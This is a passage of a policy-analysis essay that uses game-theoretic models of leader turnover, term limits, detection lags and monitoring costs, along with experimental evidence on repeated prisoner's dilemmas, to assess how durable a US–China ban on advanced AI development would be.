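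McGillivray and Smith's book, *Punishing the Prince* (2008), is more encouraging. In its model, the temptation payoff T exceeds R by a random amount that averages 1. Each leader has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period if citizens don't remove them. The example sets δ to 0.9 and Ψ to 5, and leaders get nothing after they leave, which amounts to an α of 0.

| Pair of states | Largest gain from cheating (T − R) each leader resists | Chance that cooperation breaks down in a period |
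|---|---|---|
| Citizens can remove neither leader cheaply | 1.2 | 52% |
| Two states that act as single players | 1.3 | 48% |
| Citizens can remove one leader cheaply | 34.3 (removable) and 4.3 (secure) | 1.3% |
| Citizens can remove both leaders cheaply | 34.1 | About 3 in 10¹⁵ |

In this model, turnover alone raises the chance of a breakdown only from 48 to 52 percent. Making leaders easy to remove helps far more than turnover hurts, even when only one state does it. A secure leader paired with an easily removed one will pass up a gain of 4.3 from cheating, because the other leader almost never cheats and cooperation is likely to last as long as the secure leader stays in office. Two secure leaders each expect the other to cheat soon, so neither has much reason to protect the agreement.

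If a period is a year, and an American president is removable but Xi Jinping is not, the mixed pair has about a 77 percent chance of keeping a 20-year ban without a breakdown. That figure depends heavily on how rare large temptations are. In this model, a gain of more than 7, as in the year when T jumps to 10, comes up about once in 1,100 periods, but breakthroughs in AI training could make such years much more common. The figure also holds only if the president can run again or cares about their party's fate.

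A state under an AI ban can exceed a limit on computing power by a little or a lot, and inspectors can misread what they see. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith 2005) analyses a game in which states choose how far to cooperate and observe each other imperfectly. It finds that leaders whom citizens can easily replace can commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation. A tighter limit makes cheating more attractive, but a leader who would lose office over a violation can still credibly accept one.

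When monitoring is imperfect, voters may act on a false alarm and remove a leader who complied. If false alarms are common, honest leaders have a lower q and less to lose by cheating.

### Breaches that voters can see and successors can undo

Voters can punish a breakout only if they know about it. Suppose they learn of one with probability d, and the leader suffers no penalty for an undetected one. For a leader with a δ of 0.97, a q of 0.8 and a Ψ of 4, future office is worth about 14 units, so the expected penalty is about 14d. At the standard payoffs, a 7 percent chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating, but when T jumps to 10, the chance must be about 50 percent. Foreign intelligence services might detect a secret training run quickly and still be unable to convince the cheating country's voters, because the accused leader would deny it and the accuser might not want to reveal its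 sources.

Voters will remove a leader who cheated only if they also want the ban back. The condition for removal depends on R − P, the value citizens place on mutual restraint minus the value they place on mutual racing. Citizens who think their country is winning the race may prefer mutual racing. If they do, R − P is negative and they keep the leader, even if removal itself does them no harm.

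The most serious difficulty for an AI ban is that a new leader may be unable to undo the breach. Let r be the chance that replacing the leader who cheated restores cooperation. The largest loss citizens would accept to remove that leader then falls from 3.5 times the yearly benefit of cooperation to 3.5r times. If r is 0, the model gives them no reason to remove the leader. They might still do so in anger, but if they don't, Ψ drops out of the leader's calculation again.

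The size of r depends on the kind of breach. A data centre that exceeds the agreed limit is large and easy to find, and a new president could shut it down under inspection. But a successor who inherits the weights of a forbidden model, the numbers that store what it has learned, can't easily prove that nobody has kept a copy. The partner would then have little reason to resume cooperation, because the cheating country could keep the model, change its president and still benefit from the ban. A finished superintelligence might make r irrelevant by leaving the partner unable to retaliate or the new president unable to control the system. Leader-specific punishment therefore protects a ban best against small early violations, and hardly at all against a successful breakout.

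### Renewable terms, last terms and short memories

In McGillivray and Smith's model, voters can act every year, but most real voters have to wait for an election. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' Horizon and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, compare policymakers who serve limited terms but can win new ones with policymakers who stay forever. They find that cooperation can be easier to sustain between politicians who face re-election, because an elected politician who cheats can lose office as well as the benefits of cooperation, while a permanent ruler loses only those benefits.

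*Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2017) gives exact thresholds in a related model, built to explain why term-limited democracies appear to fight about as often as autocracies. Each period is a full term of office, and an attack leads to permanent conflict between the countries, whoever governs them. The table restates the thresholds with the standard payoffs and Ψ = 4, assuming that voters always re-elect a leader who complied and dismiss one who cheated.

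| Leader | Condition for compliance | Lowest δ per term |
|---|---|---|
| Autocrat who can't lose office | δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.50 |
| Elected leader without a term limit | δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P + Ψ) | 0.17 |
| Elected leader in a last term | δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) | 0.50 |

The elected leader's threshold is slightly lower than the 0.2 in McGillivray and Smith's model because a leader who cheats loses both the job and the agreement. Even if voters are inconsistent, re-electing 80 percent of leaders who comply and 40 percent of those who cheat, the threshold rises only to 0.27.

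A leader in the first of two terms has one more term at stake, so the threshold lies between 0.17 and 0.50. It is about 0.19 if the rewards of the second term begin in the next period. (The formula that Conconi and colleagues print discounts those rewards by one period more, which gives 0.34.)

A last-term leader behaves exactly like an autocrat in this model. Neither can change their chance of staying in office, the one because it is 0 and the other because it is 1. The threshold of 0.50 is not very demanding, since an annual δ of 0.97 is about 0.89 over a four-year term. But the model assumes that leaders care about policy as much after leaving office as before. With an after-office weight of α, a last-term leader complies only if

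δ ≥ (T − R)/[T − R + α(R − P)].

For an α of 0.2, the minimum δ is 0.83, so a δ of 0.89 is only just high enough. For an α of 0, no δ is high enough. The same issue may explain why an earlier version of the work, *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation* (Sahuguet and Conconi, 2005), concluded more starkly that efficient cooperation is sustainable only if policymakers can stand for re-election.

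Voters with short memories weaken the discipline and can reverse the effect of term limits. If re-election depends heavily on recent performance and the two countries vote at different times, their leaders have reason to collude, each letting the other cheat just before an election in return for the same favour later. With the standard payoffs, taking turns gives each country an average of (4 + 1)/2, or 2.5, instead of the 3 from steady compliance. Conconi and Sahuguet conclude that term limits may help here, because leaders who can't run again gain nothing from the trade.

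Collusion of this kind is unlikely between the United States and China, because only one of them holds competitive national elections. It could matter more in a wider AI ban, where elected governments might overlook each other's oversized training runs in election years. Forgetful voters pose a simpler risk, because a president who attempts a breakout in the first year of a term has three years to turn their attention to other issues before the next election.

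The model of term limits also assumes that voters punish a leader who keeps complying after the other side has cheated. This assumption is sensible when everyone knows who cheated first. But in a dispute over an ambiguous AI project, a president who wanted to leave the ban could accuse China of a breakout, and the voters who were supposed to enforce compliance would reward the president for defecting.

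### Juniors who inherit what their seniors preserve

A leader in their last term may still have colleagues with long careers ahead. Game theorists model organisations of this kind as overlapping generations, in which members join and leave at different times and at least one always expects to be there next year. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that people with finite careers cooperate more in an organisation that lasts indefinitely than a model of a one-off interaction would predict.

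A party whose members each serve one term as a junior and then one as leader shows how this can happen. Suppose that supporting the leader takes 2 units from a junior and is worth 3 to the leader, and that juniors help only leaders who helped when they were juniors themselves. A junior then gives up 2 now to receive 3 next term, which is worthwhile if δ is at least 2/3. Leaders never return the favour, because they have no later term in which anyone could reward them. The arrangement still lasts, because each new junior wants the same support as leader. It works by putting the burden on the members with the most time left to serve, and Cremer likewise finds that giving the youngest workers the most arduous tasks can be optimal.

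Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a folk theorem for this setting, showing that players can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if their careers are long enough and overlap for long enough. Punishing an offender can harm the punishers, and rewarding them at once might also benefit the offender. According to a passage by Pearce quoted on the blog yyasuda (2005), Kandori's solution is to reward the punishers after the offender has died. In politics, ministers who resign rather than approve a breakout could return to higher posts under the next leader.

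An AI ban is vulnerable because the person with the shortest future in government makes the most important decision. A colleague with an α of 0 who is certain to spend another 15 years in government values continued cooperation at about 12 units and would resist a temptation payoff of nearly 15, while a president with the same α in their last year would give in to any temptation. The colleague's patience helps only if the colleague can stop the president or can later withhold something the president wants, such as the party's protection of the president's reputation.

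British cabinets come closer to meeting this condition than American ones. A British prime minister who loses the support of senior colleagues usually has to resign, while an American president can dismiss members of the cabinet. But a party that can easily remove its leader for breaking an AI ban can also remove them for other reasons, which lowers q. The Chinese Communist Party has the long careers that Kandori's theorem requires. But it is doubtful that its younger leaders could restrain Xi, and he began his third term without an obvious successor who would inherit what he preserved.

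New members must also know what happened before they arrived. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) studies organisations whose newcomers did not witness earlier events, so communication between generations is important. When the White House changes party, thousands of political appointees leave at about the same time. The incoming team may have heard of an AI ban mainly as something to campaign against, and it has to learn from files and career officials why its predecessors thought the other side was complying.

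### Signing a treaty to bind a successor

The leaders in these models want to keep the agreement going for themselves. In the theory of Harstad and Kessler, published in final form in 2025, present-biased governments also join treaties to bind their successors. If money is worth a share x less to a party when it is out of government, and the party has a chance p of governing in the future, it multiplies the value of everything after the present by β = 1 − (1 − p)x. With x at 60 percent and a 50 percent chance of governing, β is 0.7. A party with a 90 percent chance of governing has a β of 0.94 and much less interest in binding its successors.

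A treaty appeals to such a government because it is harder for a successor to escape than a domestic promise. A successor who breaks a domestic commitment can avoid the consequences by announcing a new one, since no other party has to agree. After a broken treaty, foreign governments can refuse to make a new agreement. Fewer governments join if the obligations begin at once. Plan A's six-year gap between the deal and the pause would suit a president who wanted most of the burden to fall on a successor.

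The successor still has to comply. A necessary condition in their model is β > 1/δ − 1, where one period is the time it takes the other parties to respond to a violation. At an annual δ of 0.97, β must be above 0.03 if they respond within a year, above 0.13 if they take four years and above 0.36 if they take ten. A β of 0.7 passes all three tests, so moderate present bias alone wouldn't undo a treaty of this sort. (Compliance also depends on how many countries take part and how likely they are to retaliate.)

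The successor in this model shares the long-run aims of the government that signed and differs only in wanting to put off the cost. Harstad and Kessler note that a government that favours environmental protection could similarly want to bind one that doesn't. This gives a cautious president a reason to sign an AI ban before a less cautious one takes over, but it doesn't give the successor a reason to keep the ban if they sincerely believe the country should build superintelligence first.

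Harstad and Kessler's theory fits narrower agreements better. It explains why governments join conventions that require the same effort however many others sign, such as the Ramsar Convention on Wetlands, which grew from 23 parties in 1975 to 172. A government with a β of 0.7 would agree to do up to 86 percent more than it would without a treaty, even if no other country did more. With a β of 0.94, the limit is 13 percent. The effort has to benefit the country making it, as protecting a local wetland does. Securing AI companies against theft or testing their models for dangerous abilities might meet that condition, but halting AI development benefits a country mostly if its rivals halt too.

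### Negotiating with an election ahead

A successor can also keep a treaty but demand better terms. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) models this. A foreign government offers concessions to a domestic one in return for a joint project. An election follows, and the winner can keep the inherited terms, bargain for better ones or walk away. A threat to walk away is credible only if the winner would rather have no deal than the existing one.

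In one of the paper's numerical examples, the foreign government values the project at 2, and the new domestic government values it at −1 plus a random shock between −1.5 and 1.5. If the inherited concession is worth 0.5, the deal continues unchanged with a probability of 1/3, the new government renegotiates it with a probability of 1/2, and it ends with a probability of 1/6. Raising the concession to 1 increases the chance that the deal continues unchanged to 1/2 and lowers the chance of renegotiation to 1/3. The chance that it ends is still 1/6, because the governments abandon the project only when no terms would benefit both of them. China could therefore make an AI ban less vulnerable to renegotiation by offering an American president relief from tariffs or export controls. This wouldn't save the ban if a successor's objection to it outweighed everything China would be willing to concede.

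If the terms don't affect who wins the election, uncertainty about the winner doesn't affect whether the governments sign. They reach a deal whenever they jointly gain from it now, because the terms divide the later gains between them without changing the total. But if voters respond to the terms, that uncertainty can affect whether the governments sign. Generous concessions make voters more inclined to protect the deal by electing the party friendlier to it. Small concessions make a hostile party attractive, because it can more credibly threaten to leave and so win more concessions.

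An approaching election therefore makes a friendly government more willing to sign a deal and a hostile one less willing. A friendly government may sign a deal that brings no immediate joint gain, because the deal improves its chance of re-election, and the foreign government may offer more than it has to in order to keep a friendly partner in office. A hostile government may reject a deal that would benefit both sides, because voters would value its toughness less after a successful deal. On this logic, an American administration that favoured an AI ban would find it easiest to negotiate shortly before the 2028 election, and a sceptical one would be easier to persuade in 2029. But an agreement signed to win an election might have weak limits.

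The finding that uncertainty about the next government doesn't prevent a deal depends on the project's benefits covering its costs each year. Buisseret and Bernhardt note that the condition for signing may change if a country has to pay start-up costs. An AI ban has large start-up costs, such as the cost of closing data centres. If a hostile successor is likely to end the ban after two years, the benefits by then may not cover those costs, and a president who supports the ban may decide not to start it.

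## Leaders' horizons inside a model of an AI ban

In most of the models above, a state that has been cheated can retaliate the following year. Under an AI ban, it might discover the cheating too late to retaliate at all. This risk is central to Gan's model of a pause.

In the model, two countries stop research on AI capabilities when one, the front-runner, is six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up. Most of its early progress comes from copying the front-runner, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. The front-runner's response window is those 12 months minus any time it needs to restart its own research.

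Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control of AI at 4, and the two share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both comply, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. In the notation used so far (Gan's letters differ), mutual compliance, R, is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, and a successful breakout, T, is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8, or 3.2. Mutual racing, P, is worth 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6. These are totals for one round of decisions, not yearly payoffs.

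Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, so the chance that they discover it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they do, the partner restarts and the cheater gets P. If they don't, the cheater gets T. Compliance pays at least as well when

e^(−mw) ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, so a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. Discovery lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, while a successful breakout gains only 0.7 over compliance. With a 12-month window, m has to be 0.032 per month, or one discovery every 31 months on average.

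Each country pays a monitoring cost of 27m at the start. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from mutual compliance, so m can't exceed 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to reach a 32 percent chance of discovery. If the window is any shorter, deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth.

### A window that shrinks during the pause

The window gets shorter over time because both countries keep adding computing power while their research does not advance. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so the later a follower cheats, the faster it catches up.

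| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of compliance after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.00, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. In Gan's model, the countries can sustain cooperation only until month 18.9, when the window falls to the critical 6.89 months, whereas Plan A's pause would last 60 months.

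The date when cooperation ends varies considerably with the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. The date is month 10.9 if the front-runner needs two months to restart, and also if computing power doubles every three months. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the front-runner would catch up in 4.4 months, so the two could never begin cooperating at the baseline monitoring cost.

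Gan describes the national payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The model covers one round of decisions at a time, so it doesn't solve the game in which governments repeatedly renew the pause. Gan notes that the prospect of renewal could make agreement easier. The model also treats each country as a single player throughout. The example therefore shows how a pause can become impossible to police while the visible gap between the countries stays the same, but month 18.9 is not a forecast.

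A leader's horizon would matter in this example because the state pays for monitoring at the start and the benefits come at the end. If the benefits come three years later, a patient state with a δ of 0.97 values the gain of 1.5 at 1.37 and would pay for an m of up to 0.051, well above the 0.032 needed on the first day. A leader with a q of 0.8 and an after-office weight, α, of 0 values the same gain at 0.70 and would pay for an m of at most 0.026, so the leader refuses the agreement. Raising α to 0.2 increases that limit to 0.031, which is still just short, but an α of about 0.24 would be enough. Halving the cost of monitoring would also be enough, even with an α of 0.

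In this model, discounting doesn't affect how much monitoring is needed to deter a breakout, because the consequences of success and discovery arrive on the same date. Gan points out that if governments discounted events during the pause, a late discovery would hurt a cheater less, so deterrence would require more monitoring. But in Gan's tests, changing the discount rate moved the final date less than changing computing growth or the cost of monitoring did.

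### Cheating that goes unpunished for years

A repeated game can include what Gan leaves out, the value of cooperation in later years. The one below is a new illustration and not a published model. A state that cheats gets T every year for L years before its partner detects the breakout and responds. After that, both get P forever. With a constant discount factor x, cheating is worth

T(1 − x^L)/(1 − x) + Px^L/(1 − x),

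and complying is worth R/(1 − x). Multiplying both by (1 − x) and rearranging, compliance pays at least as well when

x^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

When L is 1, this is the original threshold. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derives the same condition for a continuous-time game, where the detection lag and the discount rate appear only as a product. Doubling the lag is therefore as harmful as doubling the discount rate.

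The table gives the longest lag, in whole years, at which each decision-maker still complies. It uses R = 3, P = 2, δ = 0.97 and q = 0.8. In the last column, the temptation payoff is 10 in every year of the lag.

| Who decides | Longest lag, T = 4 | Longest lag, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient state | 22 years | 4 years |
| Leader with α = 0.5 | 18 years | 2 years |
| Leader with α = 0.2 | 10 years | 1 year |
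| Leader with α = 0 | 2 years | None |

A patient state would keep the ban even if a breakout could stay hidden for two decades, but a leader who cares only about the years in office would keep it only if detection were expected within two years. A small weight on the years after office makes even more difference here than the equivalent discount factor suggests. A leader with an α of 0.2 would keep the ban with a detection lag of up to ten years, while the equivalent factor of 0.90 would put the limit at six. The factor gives a lower limit because it assumes that punishment begins the next year. In this model the punishment falls in distant years, which such a leader discounts almost as a citizen does.

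A leader with a fixed departure date gives a less obvious result. If α is 0.2 and the leader is certain to serve eight years, counting this one, the longest tolerable lag is six years. With four years to serve it is ten, and in the last year it is 19. The leader who has most to gain from slow detection is the one who will hold office throughout the undetected years and leave at about the time the punishment starts. A president in the last year can enjoy only one year of a secret lead at full value. So if detection is slow, a newly elected president who expects two terms may be a greater risk to the ban than one about to leave. (This doesn't apply if α is 0.)

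Negotiators can shorten the lag more easily than they can extend a leader's time in office. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a built-in processor that makes verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. They suggest that inspectors test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices through production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. With 5,000, the chance would be above 99 percent. The method is much weaker against small thefts, because getting a powerful model out of the system might take only one compromised device, which the sample would miss 99.9 percent of the time.

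### Breakouts that take years to pay

If detection is slow, a cheater gains before it is punished. In a real breakout, as in a debt default, the costs might come first, because a state would have to divert chips, build hidden data centres and train a model before it had anything to use. If the gain is three years away, a leader with an effective discount factor of 0.776 values it at 47 percent of its full worth (0.776³), while a patient state values it at 91 percent.

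This is a serious objection to the idea that short-serving leaders endanger an AI ban. It is strongest if a breakout would succeed for good, because impatience then protects the ban. Suppose a secret programme lowers a country's payoff by one unit a year for three years and then gives it an advantage that its partner can never reverse. The patient state would start the programme for an advantage worth only 0.10 units a year, while the leader with an α of 0 would want 1.14, or about 12 times as much.

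The result reverses if the breakout brings a one-time prize in three years but loses the country one unit of cooperation a year, starting next year. An impatient leader values the prize less than a patient state does, but also gives less weight to the decades of lost cooperation, most of which come after the prize.

| Who decides | Smallest permanent advantage that justifies a breakout (units a year) | Smallest one-time prize that justifies a breakout (units) |
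|---|---|---|
| Patient state | 0.10 | 35 |
| Leader with α = 0.2 | 0.32 | 17 |
| Leader with α = 0 | 1.14 | 7.4 |

Impatience is therefore dangerous when the gain is temporary and the damage lasts, and helpful when the gain lasts but the losses come first. A forbidden model that gives a country a year of military or commercial advantage before its rival catches up belongs in the last column. A superintelligence that its makers could control and that permanently settled the contest belongs in the middle one. Many supporters of a ban most fear this second kind of breakout, and they might not want more patient leaders if they are trying to prevent it.

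### Patience as a reason to fight or hold out

Economists have made the same objection about conflict in general. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, model rivals who interact over time and find that conflict wastes more when the rivals value the future more. The waste also increases with the rivals' initial resources, how fast those resources could grow, and how effective conflict is. Computing power grows very quickly, and AI might make conflict more effective, so under this model patience could do harm in an AI race.

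Gan cites a related model by Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas, *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), in which rational, fully informed rivals can still fight because an advantage won today also brings gains in the future. In a simple example, two rivals at peace each get 3 units a year, after spending 1 unit a year on guarding against the other. If they fight, each loses 10 units this year and has an even chance of winning. From next year onwards, the winner takes both sides' income and no longer spends anything on guarding, so it gets 8 units a year, while the loser gets nothing.

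Peace is worth 3/(1 − x) to each rival and fighting is worth 4x/(1 − x) − 10, where x is the discount factor. Fighting is better if x is above 13/14, or about 0.93. The patient state, with an x of 0.97, values fighting at 119 and peace at 100, while the leader with an x of 0.776 values fighting at 4 and peace at 13. Like patience, concern for the years after office makes fighting more attractive, because the winner's gains last long after the leader has gone. A leader who gives those years a weight α of 0.2 prefers peace, but one with an α of 0.5 prefers to fight.

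The example assumes that one side wins. If fighting, or racing to superintelligence, might destroy both sides, each year of the winner's prize is worth less. At a δ of 0.97, fighting stops being worthwhile once the chance of destroying both sides passes 15 percent, and at 25 percent no amount of patience can justify it. Gan's example sets the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race at 40 percent. So the argument that patience harms cooperation applies most to governments that think they could win an AI race and survive it, and little to those that expect a race to end in disaster.

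Fearon's concern is with reaching an agreement in the first place. Two states that both want a treaty still have to choose its terms, and each can hold out in the hope that the other will give way. The longer they expect the treaty to last, the more the better terms are worth. Fearon models this as a war of attrition, in which delay costs both sides until one concedes. If they don't agree immediately, and x and y are the values to one state of the terms it prefers and those its rival prefers, the average wait is

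(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where r is the annual discount rate and c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs of having no agreement. In Fearon's numerical example, x is 1, y is 0, both costs are 5 and r is 0.1, so the average wait is one year. Two patient states with a δ of 0.97 would take 3.3 years on average, and two leaders with an effective discount factor of 0.776 would take less than five months.

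In Fearon's reading of the early Cold War, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought it worth bearing the cost of an arms race for several years to get better terms. Dulles argued in a June 1955 memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. A president who expected to leave office soon and didn't care who got the credit later would have had less reason to wait. Many Americans who oppose an AI ban today make a similar case for staying ahead of China.

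Deadlines also produced concessions in trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. But negotiators let three such deadlines pass in the Uruguay Round of the 1980s and 1990s. The end of a president's term might similarly prompt concessions in talks on an AI ban, but it wouldn't guarantee them.

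Fearon does not claim that patience always causes delay. His war of attrition allows only two possible treaties, and the effect of patience is theoretically unclear when states can propose any compromise. If both governments thought that each month of racing carried a real risk of disaster, their costs of delay, c₁ and c₂, would be large and even very patient states would settle quickly. Short horizons may still explain why a ban could be easier to sign than to keep, since leaders who care little about the distant future have less reason to fight over its terms or to honour them.

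### When AI progress fits inside one term

Most of these results depend on how soon the benefits and harms of a breakout would arrive. In the scenario that Gan uses, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. That would fit easily into a four-year term.

A leader who ignores the years after leaving office puts a weight of 0.68 on an outcome 18 months away, while a patient state puts 0.96 on it. For an outcome ten years away, the weights are 0.08 and 0.74. Fast progress therefore removes most of the difference between the two. If both the prize and the catastrophe would come within 18 months, the leader can't enjoy the prize and leave the catastrophe to a successor. Fast progress also leaves little time for the repeated game, because promising good behaviour in 2045 can't deter somebody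 who expects to settle the contest in 2031.

The leader's choice then depends on how dangerous he or she thinks a breakout would be. With Gan's values, mutual compliance is worth 2.5 and a lone breakout is worth 5(1 − p) − 0.8, where p is the chance that it ends in catastrophe. At Gan's 20 percent, the breakout is worth 3.2, which makes it tempting. If the leader puts the chance above 34 percent, it is worth less than compliance, and the leader doesn't need to be deterred. A briefing that raised a president's estimate from 20 to 40 percent would do more for a ban than any realistic change in the length of a presidency.

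Fear also weakens the threat to retaliate. When Gan replaces the example's risks with the scenario's, which include an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start, the front-runner would rather let the follower cheat than join the race. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause has made racing less dangerous. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the countries can then sustain the pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Even a patient, well-informed government might therefore find it hard to defend a ban by threatening to race.

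Short horizons are most harmful when the benefit comes within a leader's term and the catastrophe comes well after it. Suppose a breakout brings a benefit next year and a disaster in year ten. The patient state accepts this only if the disaster is less than 1.3 times as large as the benefit. A leader with an α of 0.2 accepts a disaster up to 3.9 times as large, and one with an α of 0 up to 9.8 times. A government might be in this position if a forbidden system brought growth and military power quickly while people lost control of it slowly. We don't know whether AI will end up more like this or more like the 18-month scenario, and leaders may well choose to believe whichever suits them.

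### Successors who want something else

Political turnover can also end a ban even when every leader involved is perfectly patient. A new president may think the country is better off racing, which puts R below P in the game's notation. If R falls to 1.5 while P stays at 2 and T at 4, the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) is 1.25, which is higher than any possible discount factor. Patience then weakens the ban further, because a patient opponent gives more weight to the losses from staying in it for decades.

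Impatience and disagreement with the ban call for different remedies. Faster detection and voters who punish a broken promise can restrain a leader who values the ban but is tempted to cheat, but they do little to restrain one who campaigned against it and won. Better monitoring would not stop such a leader from withdrawing openly, as George W. Bush did when he took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

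The risk of exit accumulates over a long agreement. A ban that ran from the middle of 2029 to the middle of 2049 would cross five presidential inaugurations. If each new term carried a 10 percent chance of exit, the ban would have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of surviving all five. Plan A's deal would cross two inaugurations before its restart in 2040, so it would have an 81 percent chance of surviving until then. For the 20-year ban to have a 90 percent chance, the risk per term would have to be about 2 percent.

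The 10 percent risk per term and the independence of the terms are both assumptions. If the true risk were equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent in every term, the average would still be 10 percent, but the chance of surviving five terms would be 0.66 instead of 0.59, because a ban that survives its first few terms is more likely to be one with zero risk. The risk might also fall over time if parties and companies adjusted to the ban, or rise if a breakout became easier. The calculation covers only one country. A single change of leadership in China with the same 10 percent risk would lower the 0.59 to 0.53.

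The risk that one side will leave the ban affects the other side long before anyone leaves. Suppose China is patient, with δ = 0.97, and expects the United States to stay in the ban each year with probability s. China benefits from cooperation next year only if the United States is still cooperating, so China's effective discount factor is δs. A 10 percent chance of exit per four-year term makes s about 0.974. The table spreads the risk evenly over the term and uses the standard payoffs, with T = 4.

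| Chance of US exit per term | China's effective discount factor | Longest detection lag China tolerates | Chance that the ban survives five new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 22 years | 1 |
| 10% | 0.94 | 12 years | 0.59 |
| 30% | 0.89 | 5 years | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 3 years | 0.03 |

At a 50 percent risk per term, a China with perfectly secure leadership would behave much like a politician who had a 16 percent chance of losing office each year and didn't care what happened afterwards. Long-serving leaders in one country can't make up for this, because the uncertainty comes from the other country.

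A new president is most likely to leave the ban soon after taking office, so the risk is uneven over a term. If the risk is 30 percent at each inauguration and zero at other times, future cooperation is worth 9.1 units to China in the first year of an American term and 6.8 in the last. If the temptation payoff jumped to 10, China would gain 7 by cheating, so it would keep the ban in any of the first three years and break it in the fourth. Washington would expect this and have its own reason to cheat before the election.

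Governments may not always think this way. Fearon observes that during the Cold War, until the later Gorbachev years, neither American nor Soviet leaders seemed to worry much that the other side was too impatient or too politically volatile to keep a deal. By then the two countries had been negotiating over nuclear weapons for decades, through several changes of leader on both sides, and the parties to an AI ban would start without that experience.

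## Laboratory games with short horizons and replaced decision-makers

Nobody can randomly assign presidents terms of different lengths to see who keeps an agreement, but experimenters can vary how long volunteers expect a game to last. Two people play the prisoner's dilemma for money, and after each round a computer decides at random whether they play another. If the chance of another round is 0.75, a dollar earned in that round is worth 75 cents now, so the continuation probability stands in for the discount factor, δ. It also resembles the retention probability, q, of a leader with an after-office weight, α, of 0, because a player earns nothing after the game ends. However, a laboratory game ends for both players at once, while a state's game continues under a successor when its leader leaves office.

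Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices. Participants played several games, changing partners after each one. The table gives estimates of how often people cooperate in the first round when T − R and P − S are each half of R − P.

| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
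|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Going from the shortest horizon to the longest raises cooperation by 14 percentage points among beginners and by 61 points among people playing their fifteenth game. Heads of government will probably negotiate an AI ban only once, so the beginners' result may describe them better than the experienced players' result. But they have dealt with other governments many times, and their advisers have done so for longer.

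Participants' experience with one partner also affected how they treated the next. They were 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, and 6 points more likely if their previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five. If leaders learn in the same way, the collapse of one treaty could make them warier of making another with a different partner.

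A second-term president knows when their time in office will end, like a player in a game of known length. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found that players cooperated more in games that ended at random than in games of known length with the same average duration. Players who know the length often cooperate at first and cheat near the end, although the theory of unravelling predicts that they will cheat from the first round. A leader who cares nothing about the years after leaving office might therefore still keep to a ban for most of a final term.

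### Why passing the threshold is not enough

Players with a few games' experience cooperated in 49 percent of first rounds when the chance of another round (δ) was above the theoretical threshold for cooperation, and in 14 percent when it was below. An earlier experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also found that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience if δ was too low to sustain it. Patience therefore seems necessary for cooperation but not sufficient, since players still defected in about half of first rounds when δ was above the threshold.

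One reason is that the threshold assumes a partner who will certainly cooperate until somebody cheats. Suppose instead that the partner does this with probability p and otherwise always cheats. With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, complying costs 1 unit this year and preserves future cooperation worth V if the partner is cooperative. If the partner is a cheat, complying costs P − S. A leader therefore complies only if

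p(V − 1) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S).

The next table applies this to leaders with δ = 0.97 and q = 0.8, first with the standard sucker's payoff, S = 1, and then with S = −6.

| Who decides | Trust needed, S = 1 | Trust needed, S = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader with α = 0 | 29% | 76% |
| Leader with α = 0.2 | 11% | 49% |
| Patient state | 3% | 20% |

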